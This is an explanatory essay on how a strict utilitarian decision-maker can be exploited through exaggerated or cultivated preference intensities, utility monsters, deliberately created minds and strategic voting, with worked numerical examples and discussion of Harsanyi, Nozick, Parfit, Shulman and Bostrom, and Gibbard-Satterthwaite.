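# How utilitarian agents can be exploited through the intensity of felt preferences

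## What does it mean to maximise felt utility, and when is such an agent exploited?

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right act is whichever one produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Leibniz with perhaps the earliest statement of it and Jeremy Bentham with making it widely known. Strong feelings add more to the total than weak ones, so whoever feels most strongly about a utilitarian's decision tends to get their way. People who know this have a reason to fake strong feelings, to work themselves up until they really have them, or to create new beings with strong feelings on their side. This problem belongs partly to ethics and partly to game theory and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

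Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, splits textbook utilitarianism into a claim about what well-being is (for the classical writers, pleasure), a claim about how to combine different people's well-being (add it up) and a claim about what one ought to do (whatever yields the most). A strict utilitarian agent takes the adding and the maximising literally in every single choice. For each option *a* it works out

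U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is the utility that person *i* would feel if the agent chose *a*, and it picks the option with the largest U. It gives a feeling the same weight whether its holder has had it since childhood or took it up last week.

Most of what follows uses one example. Ann likes to hum at work, and Ben shares her office. Humming gives Ann a utility of 4 and Ben a utility of −1. Silence gives both of them 0.

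| Option | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humming, Ben's aversion at 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Humming, Ben's aversion at 10 | 4 | −10 | −6 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent puts Ben's aversion at 1, it allows the humming and the total is 3. If it puts his aversion at 10, allowing the humming would give a total of −6, so the agent forbids it and the total is 0. Any figure above 4 would have the same effect. The agent's decision therefore depends on where it gets its figure for Ben and on what that figure measures.

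### Which preferences have an intensity

Felt utility could measure pleasure and pain. Perhaps the humming is unpleasant to hear, like a dripping tap. It could also measure felt desire, a state like hunger, craving, fear or disgust that pulls a person's attention towards a thing or away from it. Pleasures and felt desires usually go together, but not always. An addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much enjoyment, and some people with depression enjoy a meal once it is in front of them, though they felt no pull towards it beforehand. A person can feel how strong either kind of state is. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, among philosophers who take well-being to consist in getting what one wants, almost all agree that a stronger desire makes its satisfaction more beneficial and its frustration worse. Here "felt preference" covers both kinds of state, and "intensity"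 means how strongly a person feels one, expressed as a number that the agent can weigh against other people's.

Preferences inferred from choice, by contrast, show how a person ranks options but not how strongly they feel about them. If Ben walks out whenever Ann starts humming, an observer can conclude that he prefers the corridor to the humming, but he might be in agony, or he might be faintly irritated and fond of the corridor. People also choose to do many things, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any attraction to them.

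Even pleasure may not have an intensity in the required sense. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* recounts an attempt to rate pleasures as different as first kisses and Bergman films in units of one bite of a burger. The raters disagreed because, the essay argues, they were working out how many bites they would give up for each experience, which is a preference, rather than detecting amounts of a single sensation. This is a fair objection to measuring all pleasures on one scale. It is a much weaker objection to comparisons within one kind of experience, since it would be odd to deny that a headache can get worse.

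One way to measure the intensity of feelings is to count just-noticeable differences. A pleasure scores *n* if it takes *n* barely detectable steps to reach it from no pleasure at all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite a Bentham manuscript of 1782 and the economist Francis Edgeworth's work of 1881 for this method, which assumes that one step is worth the same in everybody. They note that, on this assumption, a person with finer discrimination gains more well-being from the same rise in income. A utilitarian using this scale would therefore have a standing reason to favour more sensitive people. Another method infers intensity from hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons, but this rules out the possibility that the same bodily change could matter more to a person in one situation than in another.

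Comparing such numbers between people is harder still, though felt states provide a better basis for comparison than choices do. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that comparisons of preference satisfaction face a serious conceptual problem that does not arise for desires, and that people can make at least a limited range of objective comparisons between desires. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, tries to explain how. On his account, felt pleasantness and unpleasantness are among the basic facts that determine what a person desires, so comparisons of desire can rest on more than behaviour. Neither proposal gives the agent a direct way to measure intensity, but they make it reasonable to suppose that there is a fact about whether Ben minds the humming more than Ann enjoys it.

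### Why choices alone cannot supply the numbers

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed economists how to build a utility scale from a person's choices between gambles. The numbers on this scale at first look like intensities. Suppose that Ben prefers silence to humming, and humming to a day of drilling next door. He chooses between humming for certain and a gamble that brings drilling with some probability and silence otherwise, and we vary the probability until he is indifferent. If he is indifferent when the chance of drilling is one in ten, humming lies a tenth of the way down from silence to drilling. With silence at 0 and drilling at −10, humming is at −1.

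But the value of −10 for drilling was arbitrary. If we set it at −100 instead, humming comes to −10, and the new scale predicts all of Ben's choices equally well. In general, if a function *u* represents a person's choices between gambles, so does *au + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Ben's choices determine the ratios between the gaps on his scale, but not its unit or zero point.

Leaving the zero point open does no harm while the same people exist whatever the agent does, because adding a constant to Ben's utilities shifts the total of every option equally. But leaving the unit open can change the agent's choice. On Ben's first scale the agent allows the humming, and on his second it forbids it, although his dispositions to choose are identical in both. As Greaves puts it, a sum of such utilities across people is not well defined, since each person's scale comes from a separate ranking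 and nothing links the scales. Adding them requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities by a common rule, yields numbers that can be added, but the choice of rule then determines how one person's gains compare with another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the best-known argument for adding up utilities. Its aggregation theorem starts from two assumptions. The first is that the rankings of gambles by how good they are for each person, and by how good they are overall, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The second is the Pareto principle, which says that if one gamble is at least as good as another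 for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents overall goodness.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the proof's simple core with pieces of fruit. Two people may each get a piece. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get fruit or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets fruit. Each person has the same even chance in both gambles, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good. The outcome where neither gets fruit is assigned a value of zero. Half the value of both getting fruit must then equal half the value of only the first person getting it plus half the value of only the second getting it, so the value of both getting fruit is the sum of the other two values. The value of only one person getting fruit is that person's own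 utility multiplied by a weight, which is the moral importance of moving that person from the bottom of their scale to the top while the other stays at the bottom.

No premise determines those weights. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen restates an old criticism that expected utility theory cannot separate a person's weight from that person's utility, because doubling one and halving the other leaves their product unchanged. In the office example, the agent allows the humming as long as 4 times Ann's weight exceeds Ben's weight. Multiplying Ben's weight by ten reverses the decision, just as it would be reversed if he minded the noise ten times as much.

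If people's levels of well-being are already comparable, adding a principle of impartiality can close the gap. Under this principle, it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, so everyone must be placed on the same utility scale. This argument assumes that well-being can be compared between people. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has to act as if such comparisons made sense even where there are too few facts to support them.

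Amartya Sen raised the separate worry that the utilities in the theorem may not be amounts of well-being. If they were its square root, for example, two people at 5 each would have a higher total utility than one at 10 and one at 0 (about 4.5 against 3.2), even though total well-being is the same in both cases. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. The dispute doesn't affect the strict utilitarian agent, which by definition adds felt intensities themselves, on one common scale and with equal weights. But the agent still has to find out what those intensities are, and for that it depends heavily on what Ben says and does.

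### What counts as exploitation

Suppose the humming bothers Ben at an intensity of 1, but he gets the agent to act as if it were 10. The humming stops, which leaves Ben better off by 1 and Ann worse off by 4, so the total falls from 3 to 0. This is an example of exploitation, which here means that a party gains by changing what it reports or feels, because the agent responds to the change, and total utility ends up lower than it would otherwise have been.

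Exploitation requires both parts of the definition. If Ben inflates his aversion from 1 to 3, the agent still allows the humming and he gains nothing. If his aversion is really 6 but the agent has misread it as 2, he gains by exaggerating enough that the agent forbids the humming. His exaggeration is dishonest, but it corrects the agent's mistake and raises the total from −2 to 0.

Decision theorists use "exploited" in a different sense. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss, known as a money pump. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the same tea, three pence poorer. The strict utilitarian agent can't be exploited this way, at least while everyone's feelings stay the same. It accepts a swap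 only when total felt utility (or the expected total, where chance is involved) goes up, and no series of such swaps can end in a certain loss. Ben can exploit the agent without trades or any inconsistency in its ranking, as long as he has some influence over a number that goes into one of its decisions.

It is also not exploitation when the agent gives more to someone whose need is real and unchosen. Suppose Ben was born with a condition that makes repetitive sounds painful, and his aversion is truly 10 and would be 10 even if nobody noticed. The agent forbids the humming, and the total is 0 instead of −6. Ann still loses 4, and she may have a grievance. The essay collection *Preferences* opens with two philosophers who would answer her differently. John Rawls holds that desires, however intense, are "not by themselves reasons in matters of justice", while William James holds that any creature's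 demand ought to be met unless it conflicts with another creature's demand. But her grievance would be about fairness, since nobody has manipulated the agent and, given Ben's condition, a total of 3 was never possible. Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains far more from resources than others lose by giving them up, does not exploit the agent either, as long as it did not develop its appetites to get more resources.

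The test is therefore whether Ben's claim would have been as strong if the agent did not reward strong claims. He can fail it by overstatement, reporting a 10 that he does not feel. He can also fail it by acquired sensitivity, coming to feel a real 10 because the agent rewards it, whether or not he knows the reason. In the second case the agent chooses correctly at the time, since 0 is better than −6, and there is a loss only in comparison with what would have happened if Ben had stayed at 1. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Ben changes his preference so that the agent will change the facts, whereas an agent able to remove his aversion would prefer to do that, for a total of 4.

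Ben's remaining option is to create beings who have the feeling. Four are enough if each loses 1 from humming and has a life worth exactly 0 in silence. Humming then totals 4 − 1 − 4 = −1, so the agent forbids it. The zero point, which made no difference before, now matters because the number of people is no longer the same in every outcome. If each creature's life in silence is worth 1 instead of 0, silence totals 4, which is more than the 3 that Ann's humming produced before the creatures existed. Ann has lost just as much, but the total has risen, so by the definition above Ben has exploited nobody.

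## What is a utility monster, and could one exist?

A utility monster is a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Robert Nozick introduced the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he complained that utilitarianism "seems to require that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He expected readers to find this unacceptable and to reject the theory. He was also arguing against the broader idea that the state may harm some people whenever this spares others a greater harm. He held that people are separate beings with one life each, and that a larger gain to someone else does not compensate the person who loses.

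If a strict utilitarian agent would give everything to a utility monster that happened to appear, other people have a reason to create one, even though the monster Nozick describes does not exploit the agent.

### How much a monster gets

Suppose the agent has 10 units of food to divide between an ordinary person and a monster. The ordinary person gets a utility of ln(1 + x) from x units, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first unit adds 0.69, and the tenth adds only 0.10. The person's marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with more food, is 1/(1 + x), which starts at 1 and falls as the person eats more.

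Suppose the monster gets a utility of 2y from y units of food. Its marginal utility is always 2, and the ordinary person's is never above 1, so moving food from the person to the monster always raises total utility. The agent therefore gives the monster all the food, whether there are 10 units or 10 million.

Now let the monster's utility be 5 ln(1 + y), which is five times what an ordinary person would get from the same meal. Its marginal utility, 5/(1 + y), falls as it eats. The agent keeps giving food to whichever of them has the higher marginal utility until the two are equal:

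1/(1 + x) = 5/(1 + y), with x + y = 10.

The solution is x = 1 and y = 9.

| Person's units | Monster's units | Total if the monster gets 2y | Total if the monster gets 5 ln(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.00 | 11.99 |
| 1 | 9 | 18.69 | 12.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.79 | 10.75 |

With 100 units to divide, the person facing this milder monster would get 16, and with larger stocks their share approaches one sixth. With 4 units or fewer they would get nothing, because the monster's marginal utility would still be at least 1 after it had eaten everything. Great sensitivity alone can therefore produce very unequal shares and, in a shortage, leave other people with nothing. But they would get nothing from every stock, however large, only if the monster's marginal utility did not fall away as it ate.

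The monster need not be happy, either. If its utility is 2y − 100, the agent still gives it all the food, and the monster ends up at −80 while the ordinary person is at 0. The agent allocates food by how much utility each further unit would add, regardless of how well off the recipient already is.

### Other kinds of monster

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, classifies monsters by the shape of their utility curves. His "universal" monster has a constant marginal utility above everyone else's, like the one that gets 2y. He compares it to a person with an implant that empties the stomach during a meal, so that they never feel full. If the constant is low, other people get something first. A monster that gets 0.25y would take everything after our ordinary person had received 3 units, when that person's marginal utility has dropped to 0.25. Barta's example is a king who lets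 his peasants eat, but never their fill. Other monsters have a utility that approaches a ceiling without reaching it, or become fully satisfied at some point, like giants who would need more food than small people but could still have enough. The last type gets more utility from each unit than from the one before.

Barta argues that only monsters with a ceiling or a point of satisfaction are possible, because the others would need infinite utility in a finite mind. That doesn't seem to follow, because a monster that gets 2y utility from y units of food reaches infinite utility only if it has infinite food. With 10 units, its utility is 20. Barta concedes that one could redefine the monster as a being that should consume everything available, which is all that Nozick's example requires.

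Some beings would receive all the resources under other moral rules but none from a strict utilitarian agent. Suppose a miserable creature has a welfare of −50, and each unit of food raises it by only 0.01. The agent gives it nothing, since even the ordinary person's tenth unit adds more. Under John Rawls's maximin principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, the creature would get all 10 units, even though they would only raise its welfare from −50 to −49.9.

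A utility monster is far more sympathetic if it starts out in misery that is easy to relieve. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, changes Nozick's example so that the monster begins in massive suffering. He wants to isolate the feature he considers distinctive of the original, that one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. He first considers resources that nobody owns, to set aside worries about rights and about how much morality can demand. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torturous agony. Utilitarians would give the monster all of these resources, and Chappell thinks they would very plausibly be right.

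He then supposes that humanity has only a few years left, and that people could relieve the monster further by giving up their resources and dying early. He admits that it is less obvious that we should do this, but he still defends the sacrifice and suggests that critics may be unfairly favouring whoever happened to hold the resources at the start.

People who accept the first of these verdicts but reject Nozick's can't object in general to one being's interests outweighing everyone else's. Chappell offers two explanations. Readers may be unable to imagine unlimited happiness and so picture a creature that is merely very happy, in which case sacrificing everyone to it would lower the total. Or they may think benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Neither explanation covers every reaction. Suppose the suffering monster is at −220 and nine other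 people are at −200, and each of ten resources can relieve the monster by 2 or anyone else by 1. Giving the monster all ten relieves 20 units of suffering and brings everyone level, while giving one to each relieves only 11, yet some people would prefer to spread them. Prioritarianism also has its own monster, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. This being is so badly off that the slightest relief to it justifies great harm to everyone else.

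A monster can have ordinary feelings if the agent counts people in an unusual way. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, start from a theory of personal identity on which, if one person will later split into two, two people already share the body before the split. Six diners are dividing a cherry pie into six slices. One slice gives a diner 32 units of utility and each further slice gives half as much as the last, so a whole pie gives 63. One diner then announces that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week. On this theory, a hundred people already share his body. If he gets the whole pie instead of one slice, the other five diners lose 160 units in total, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100.

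Briggs and Nolan also consider Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose personality changes completely every 137 years. If each 137-year stretch of his life is a distinct person, infinitely many people attend his 300th birthday party. Two ordinary guests then count for nothing in the average, and someone trying to maximise average well-being could make them work in a mine for years to get him a diamond.

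The agent can avoid both results by counting feelings instead of people, since there is only one experience of eating the pie. Briggs and Nolan discuss a similar solution, which adds up the well-being of momentary stages of people. Its main drawback is that a life that goes from misery to contentment seems to be worth no more than the same life in reverse, though many people think the first is better. If the agent counts people, anyone can get the pie by arranging to split later.

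A large population can have the same effect as a single intense being. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A thousand lives with a utility of 5 each total 5,000, and a million lives at 0.01 each total 10,000, so a utilitarian prefers the second population. A large group can also have nearly constant marginal utility even though none of its members does. If *n* ordinary people share 10 units of food equally, their combined utility is n ln(1 + 10/n), or 2.40 for one person, 6.93 for ten and 9.95 for a thousand. An agent dividing food between one person and a thousand others would give the thousand 99.9% of it. This seems fair because everyone gets the same amount, but it is less comfortable if somebody can add members to the group at will.

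According to *Humans are utility monsters*, an essay on an internet forum, most people already accept utility monsters because humans are utility monsters relative to other animals. When people plan a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up what the squirrels in the valley will lose. The essay gives a rough figure of 10¹⁵ ants in the world, so even tiny losses to each animal could add up to a lot. But the planners give the animals a weight of roughly zero, rather than calculating that humans gain more than the animals lose. Human appetites for most things also fade as they are satisfied. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people tolerate extreme inequality in whose interests count, but poor evidence that humans are exceptionally efficient at turning resources into well-being.

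### Replies to the thought experiment

Parfit thought that Nozick's example had little force because nobody can imagine the monster's life. In a passage Barta quotes, he argues that its quality of life would have to be millions of times as high as that of anyone we know. The arithmetic supports him in the case of a monster that takes everyone's food. If a billion people have 10 units of food each, their total utility on our curve is 2.4 billion, and the monster would have to gain more than that to justify taking it all.

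However, a monster could also gain hugely by being relieved of terrible suffering, even if its life never became wonderful. Chappell takes this route because he doubts that making a happy life very long would produce a big enough gain. It would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years are not worth twice as much as fifty. He sees no such limit on how bad accumulated suffering can be. A monster could also take much less than the whole world. In the office example, Ben gets his way with any aversion above 4, which is easy to imagine. Barta adds that a merely possible monster can still test a moral theory, and that people may one day be able to build one.

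Daniel Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) challenges the utility numbers instead. If utilities only show how each person ranks options, the size of any difference between them is arbitrary, so the rankings can't make one being's gain "enormously greater" than another's loss. Hausman adds that measuring utilities through gambles doesn't make the monster possible either. As the drilling example showed, this is a strong objection if the utilities come from choices. It is weaker against felt intensities. If nobody can compare those either, the agent can't decide whether Ann's enjoyment outweighs Ben's irritation, so the objection rules out the utilitarian agent along with the monster. Barta also suggests that utilities might be easier to compare with artificial minds whose inner workings were open to inspection, though this assumes that we would know which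 workings correspond to strong feelings.

Some utilitarians accept that we should feed the monster. Briggs and Nolan describe two defences of the equivalent conclusion about their pie. The first is that a conclusion may not be much worse for offending common sense, since Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had to persuade a sceptical public that everyone mattered equally, including slaves and women. The second is that people's intuitions about very strange cases may be unreliable, but Briggs and Nolan point out that this defence loses its force if such cases become common. Nozick's own answer was to limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of others, but a strict utilitarian agent by definition doesn't observe such limits.

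### Nine ways to build a super-beneficiary

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that advanced technology could make something like Nozick's monster real, assuming that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. The paper uses the neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. It distinguishes super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more because of their higher moral status, even if those interests were no stronger. It lists nine ways digital minds might get more well-being than humans from the same resources.

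| Path | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Minds copy themselves as fast as people can supply hardware |
| Cost of living | Minds need no food, housing or medical care |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware fits many years of experience into one calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | Designers remove boredom and much of the pain in human life |
| Hedonic range | Minds feel pleasures more intense than any human can |
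| Inexpensive preferences | Minds want things that are easy to provide, such as one press of a red button |
| Preference strength | Minds want things more strongly than any human does |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Minds surpass humans in knowledge, friendship or achievement |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours turn out to be more efficient |

Not all of these would count for an agent that adds up felt utility. Knowledge and friendship count only if they feel good or satisfy a felt desire, and a wish for someone to press a red button counts only if the mind feels something about it. Comparing the strength of preferences across minds requires a common scale, and some proposed scales give everyone an equal say, which mostly prevents a mind from becoming a utility monster through stronger preferences.

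The easier ways to create a utility monster don't require unusual feelings. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in a single year. Faster hardware costs more, but Shulman and Bostrom expect the amount of experience to rise roughly in proportion to the cost until speeds approach the limits of the technology.

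They are more tentative about pleasures beyond the human range, but offer an evolutionary argument for them. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, whereas no single meal or act of sex affects those chances as much per second. Evolution therefore had more reason to produce intense pain than intense pleasure. A designer wouldn't have that constraint, and might make pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad.

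Copying matters most for the debate about Nozick's monster because it avoids both Parfit's objection and Barta's. No individual copy needs a life millions of times better than ours or an appetite that never fades. As long as more resources can support another happy copy, the group's total utility rises roughly in proportion to its resources. So a group of copies can behave like the monster that gets 2y, even if each member is quickly satisfied.

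### Making super-beneficiaries and living with them

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether we should create super-beneficiaries from how we should treat them once they exist. If creating good new lives is valuable, filling the future with super-beneficiaries looks very attractive. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have reason to oppose such beings because their claims would take resources away from us. One argument in his support is that morality is concerned with making existing people happy, so nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. A strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people would reject. Weaker versions give extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else.

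Once the super-beneficiaries exist, this argument no longer applies, because they too are existing people. A simple utilitarian would give them all the resources and let humanity perish if humans were of no further use. Less demanding principles can also harm humans. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and digital minds qualify for it. If they multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money so that everyone benefits equally wouldn't save the humans either, since a sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

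This gap between the two questions also came up in the discussion of the forum essay. One commenter imagined an innocent being that suffers unimaginably unless someone gives it five dollars. We might prefer that it had never existed but still want to pay once it does. Another commenter recalled the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison of preferences to debts, in which paying existing debts is good but taking on new ones in order to pay them gains nothing. Singer himself rejected this model because it implies that voluntary human extinction would be a good outcome. The strict utilitarian agent ignores the comparison anyway and responds to whatever feelings are at stake in its current choice.

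Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

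That second figure depends on how quickly human wants level off. On our logarithmic curve, a person who gets 1,000 out of 10 million units has a utility of 6.9, only 43% of the 16.1 they would have with all of them. Reaching 90% would take vastly more wealth or a curve that flattens sooner. Even so, the compromise looks very good for anyone unsure which moral theory is right or who will end up in control.

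A strict utilitarian agent would reject this compromise, though. If the super-beneficiaries get 2 units of utility from each unit of resources, reserving 1,000 units for the human deprives them of 2,000 units of utility and gives the human only 6.9. The agent also has no reason to honour an earlier agreement unless breaking it would lower total utility. Shulman and Bostrom think such a compromise is harder to keep stable than to describe. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it.

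More recent writing has focused on how badly existing moral principles handle such beings. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that all three endorse general principles that could lead us to put human interests far below those of other beings, then recommend fairly conservative policies without addressing this implication. The same criticism applies to anyone who wants to add up interests across species and kinds of mind but won't accept the conclusions that may follow.

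In *Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 draft, Schwitzgebel adds that appealing to individual rights doesn't fully avoid the problem. He pairs utility monsters, which cause trouble for theories that maximise total utility, with "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge at will. These cause trouble for theories of rights, because rights belong to individuals and applying them requires knowing how many individuals there are. Schwitzgebel raised both problems in *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), but the later draft works out their political consequences in more detail.

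### Minds made to press a claim

In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from that paper, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates of himself in time to register for an election. Other duplicates might appear the day before a census or apply for healthcare subsidies. If each duplicate is a person, denying it a vote or medical care seems unjust, but granting either rewards its creator. Schwitzgebel considers making duplicates wait seven years to vote, but this would only delay the problem by a few elections. Limiting each person to one duplication a year would still allow the population to grow a thousandfold in a decade. He also considers building AI systems so that having children is as slow and costly for them as it is for humans.

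One mind with the right feelings is enough to sway a strict utilitarian agent, without a million voters. Suppose the agent has 10 hours of heating to divide between Ann's house and Ben's, and each person gets ln(1 + x) units of utility from x hours. It gives each house 5 hours, for a total utility of 3.58. Ben then creates a mind that lives in his house and gets 2 units of utility from every hour of warmth there. The agent now gives his house all 10 hours. Ben's utility rises from 1.79 to 2.40, Ann's falls from 1.79 to 0, and the mind gets 20, for a total of 22.40. Ben has not exploited the agent, because the total has gone up, as it did with the contented creatures in the office example.

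Ben could also create a mind that feels no pleasure, but feels pain with an intensity of 2 for every hour that Ann's house is warm. Heating Ann's house for an hour now causes more pain than comfort, so the agent again gives Ben everything. The mind never suffers, because Ann never gets any heating. Ben still ends up with 2.40, but the total falls from 3.58 to 2.40, and this time he has exploited the agent. This mind may also need fewer resources than the first, since it requires no heating or treats, only the capacity to suffer if Ann gets her share. It resembles the creature that needed five dollars, except that Ben designed it that way.

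The agent can't use the origin of the mind's pain as a reason to dismiss it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle Bostrom earlier proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. The principle is attractive because it would be cruel to ignore a child's pain just because the parents had selfish reasons for having the child. But it also means that Ben's motives don't weaken the mind's claim.

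Shulman and Bostrom suggest regulating the creators of such minds instead. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably ration reproduction or make parents set aside enough money in advance to meet their children's needs. A person who copied himself to win an election might have to share his one vote among all the copies. Votes can be divided without hurting anyone, but an agent that counted each copy's pain at a fraction of its strength would no longer be strictly utilitarian. Permits and deposits could still work, but only if somebody imposes them before the mind exists.

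The creator might not need a mind that feels anything. Schwitzgebel (2023) warns in *The Full Rights Dilemma* that if we can't tell whether an AI system is a person, treating it as one risks sacrificing real human interests for something without interests worth the sacrifice. Ben could exploit that uncertainty with a machine that only appears to suffer, which would be a form of overstatement.

Once Ben's pain-prone mind exists, the agent faces much the same choice as it would with a natural monster. With the natural monster whose utility is 5 ln(1 + y), giving it 9 of the 10 units yields a total of 12.21, against 10.75 for an even split. The monster would exist whatever the agent did, so feeding it is a real improvement. With Ben's mind, giving Ben all the heating yields 2.40, while an even split would yield −6.42 because Ann's 5 hours would cause 10 units of pain. Giving in is again the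 better option. But if Ben had expected the agent to refuse, he would have had no reason to make the mind, and the total would have stayed at 3.58.

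## What can parties gain by overstating how much they care?

Ben doesn't need to build a mind if the agent will take his word for how he feels. Suppose it asks him and Ann to put a number on their feelings about the humming. Ann's true figure is 4 and Ben's is 1. If Ben says 5, the agent forbids the humming. If Ann expects this and says 6, the agent allows it, so Ben would do better to say 7. Nothing penalizes exaggeration, so whatever one of them says, the other can win by naming a larger number. In game theory terms, this contest has no equilibrium, because there is no pair of claims that both people would stand by once they had heard each other's. The outcome depends on who is bolder or speaks last. If Ann wins, the agent makes the right choice by luck, but if Ben wins, he has exploited it and the total is 0 instead of 3.

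The agent could refuse to accept any number above 10. Ann and Ben would then both say 10, and the agent would toss a coin, for an expected total of 1.5. In a larger office, the cap turns the decision into a majority vote. If three colleagues dislike the humming at 1 each and all say 10, they beat Ann by 30 to 10, although the humming is worth 4 to her and their dislike adds up to only 3. Still, with two options, nobody has a reason to mislead the agent about which one they prefer, only about how much. With three or more, voters also have to score the options between their best and their worst, and the cap doesn't stop them from misreporting those scores.

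### Scoring three options

In range voting, each person scores every option, here from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose three voters' true scores for options A, B and C are (10, 7, 0), (6, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The agent breaks ties by drawing lots.

| Ballots | Scores for A, B, C | Winner | True utility of the three voters | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 16, 17, 10 | B | 7, 10, 0 | 17 |
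| First voter gives B a 0 | 16, 10, 10 | A | 10, 6, 0 | 16 |
| Second voter also gives A a 0 | 10, 10, 10 | Drawn by lot | 5.67, 5.33, 3.33 | 14.33 |

The first voter's lie gains him 3 and lowers the total by 1, so he has exploited the agent. If the second voter then lies about A in the same way, both end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. Neither has then exploited the agent in our sense, but the total falls even further. Only the third voter, who told the truth throughout, benefits.

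The first voter doesn't need such a drastic lie. If he gives B a 5, A wins by 16 to 15, and he has still ranked the options correctly. The second voter can reply by lowering A from 6 to 4, so that B wins by 15 to 14. The first voter can then lower B to 3. If they keep taking turns, she reaches 0 first, leaving A with 10 and B with 11. He should then stop, because one more cut would cause the three-way tie, which is worth 5.67 to him, while B is worth 7.

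But if he goes to 0 at the start, she should back down, since A is worth 6 to her and the tie only 5.33. This is a game of chicken, in which each voter wants to convince the other that he or she will exaggerate no matter what. If they vote at the same time, both may exaggerate.

### What strategy-proof rules have to give up

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, which includes exaggerating them. Among rules that don't use chance, accept any preferences and allow at least three options to win, the only strategy-proof ones are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in 1973 and 1975. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that the theorem still holds if people report numerical scores instead of rankings.

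The scores don't help. If everyone else's ballot is fixed, each ballot the first voter could submit leads to some winner, and these winners form a menu from which he can choose. A strategy-proof rule has to give him his favourite option on the menu when he votes honestly, because otherwise he would submit a different ballot to get it. But his favourite depends only on how he ranks the options, so the rule can't respond to whether B is worth 7 to him or 1, which a utilitarian wants to know.

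Allowing chance makes more strategy-proof rules possible, because how much people like a lottery depends on how strongly they feel about each option in it. In 1977 Gibbard identified every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into lotteries. Each is a random mixture of simpler rules, which either look at only one person's ballot or rule out all but two options in advance. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) explains that only one of these rules also treats all voters alike and always elects an option that everyone ranks first. That rule is uniform random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. If your ballot is drawn, the option you named wins, and otherwise your ballot makes no difference, so you can't gain by lying.

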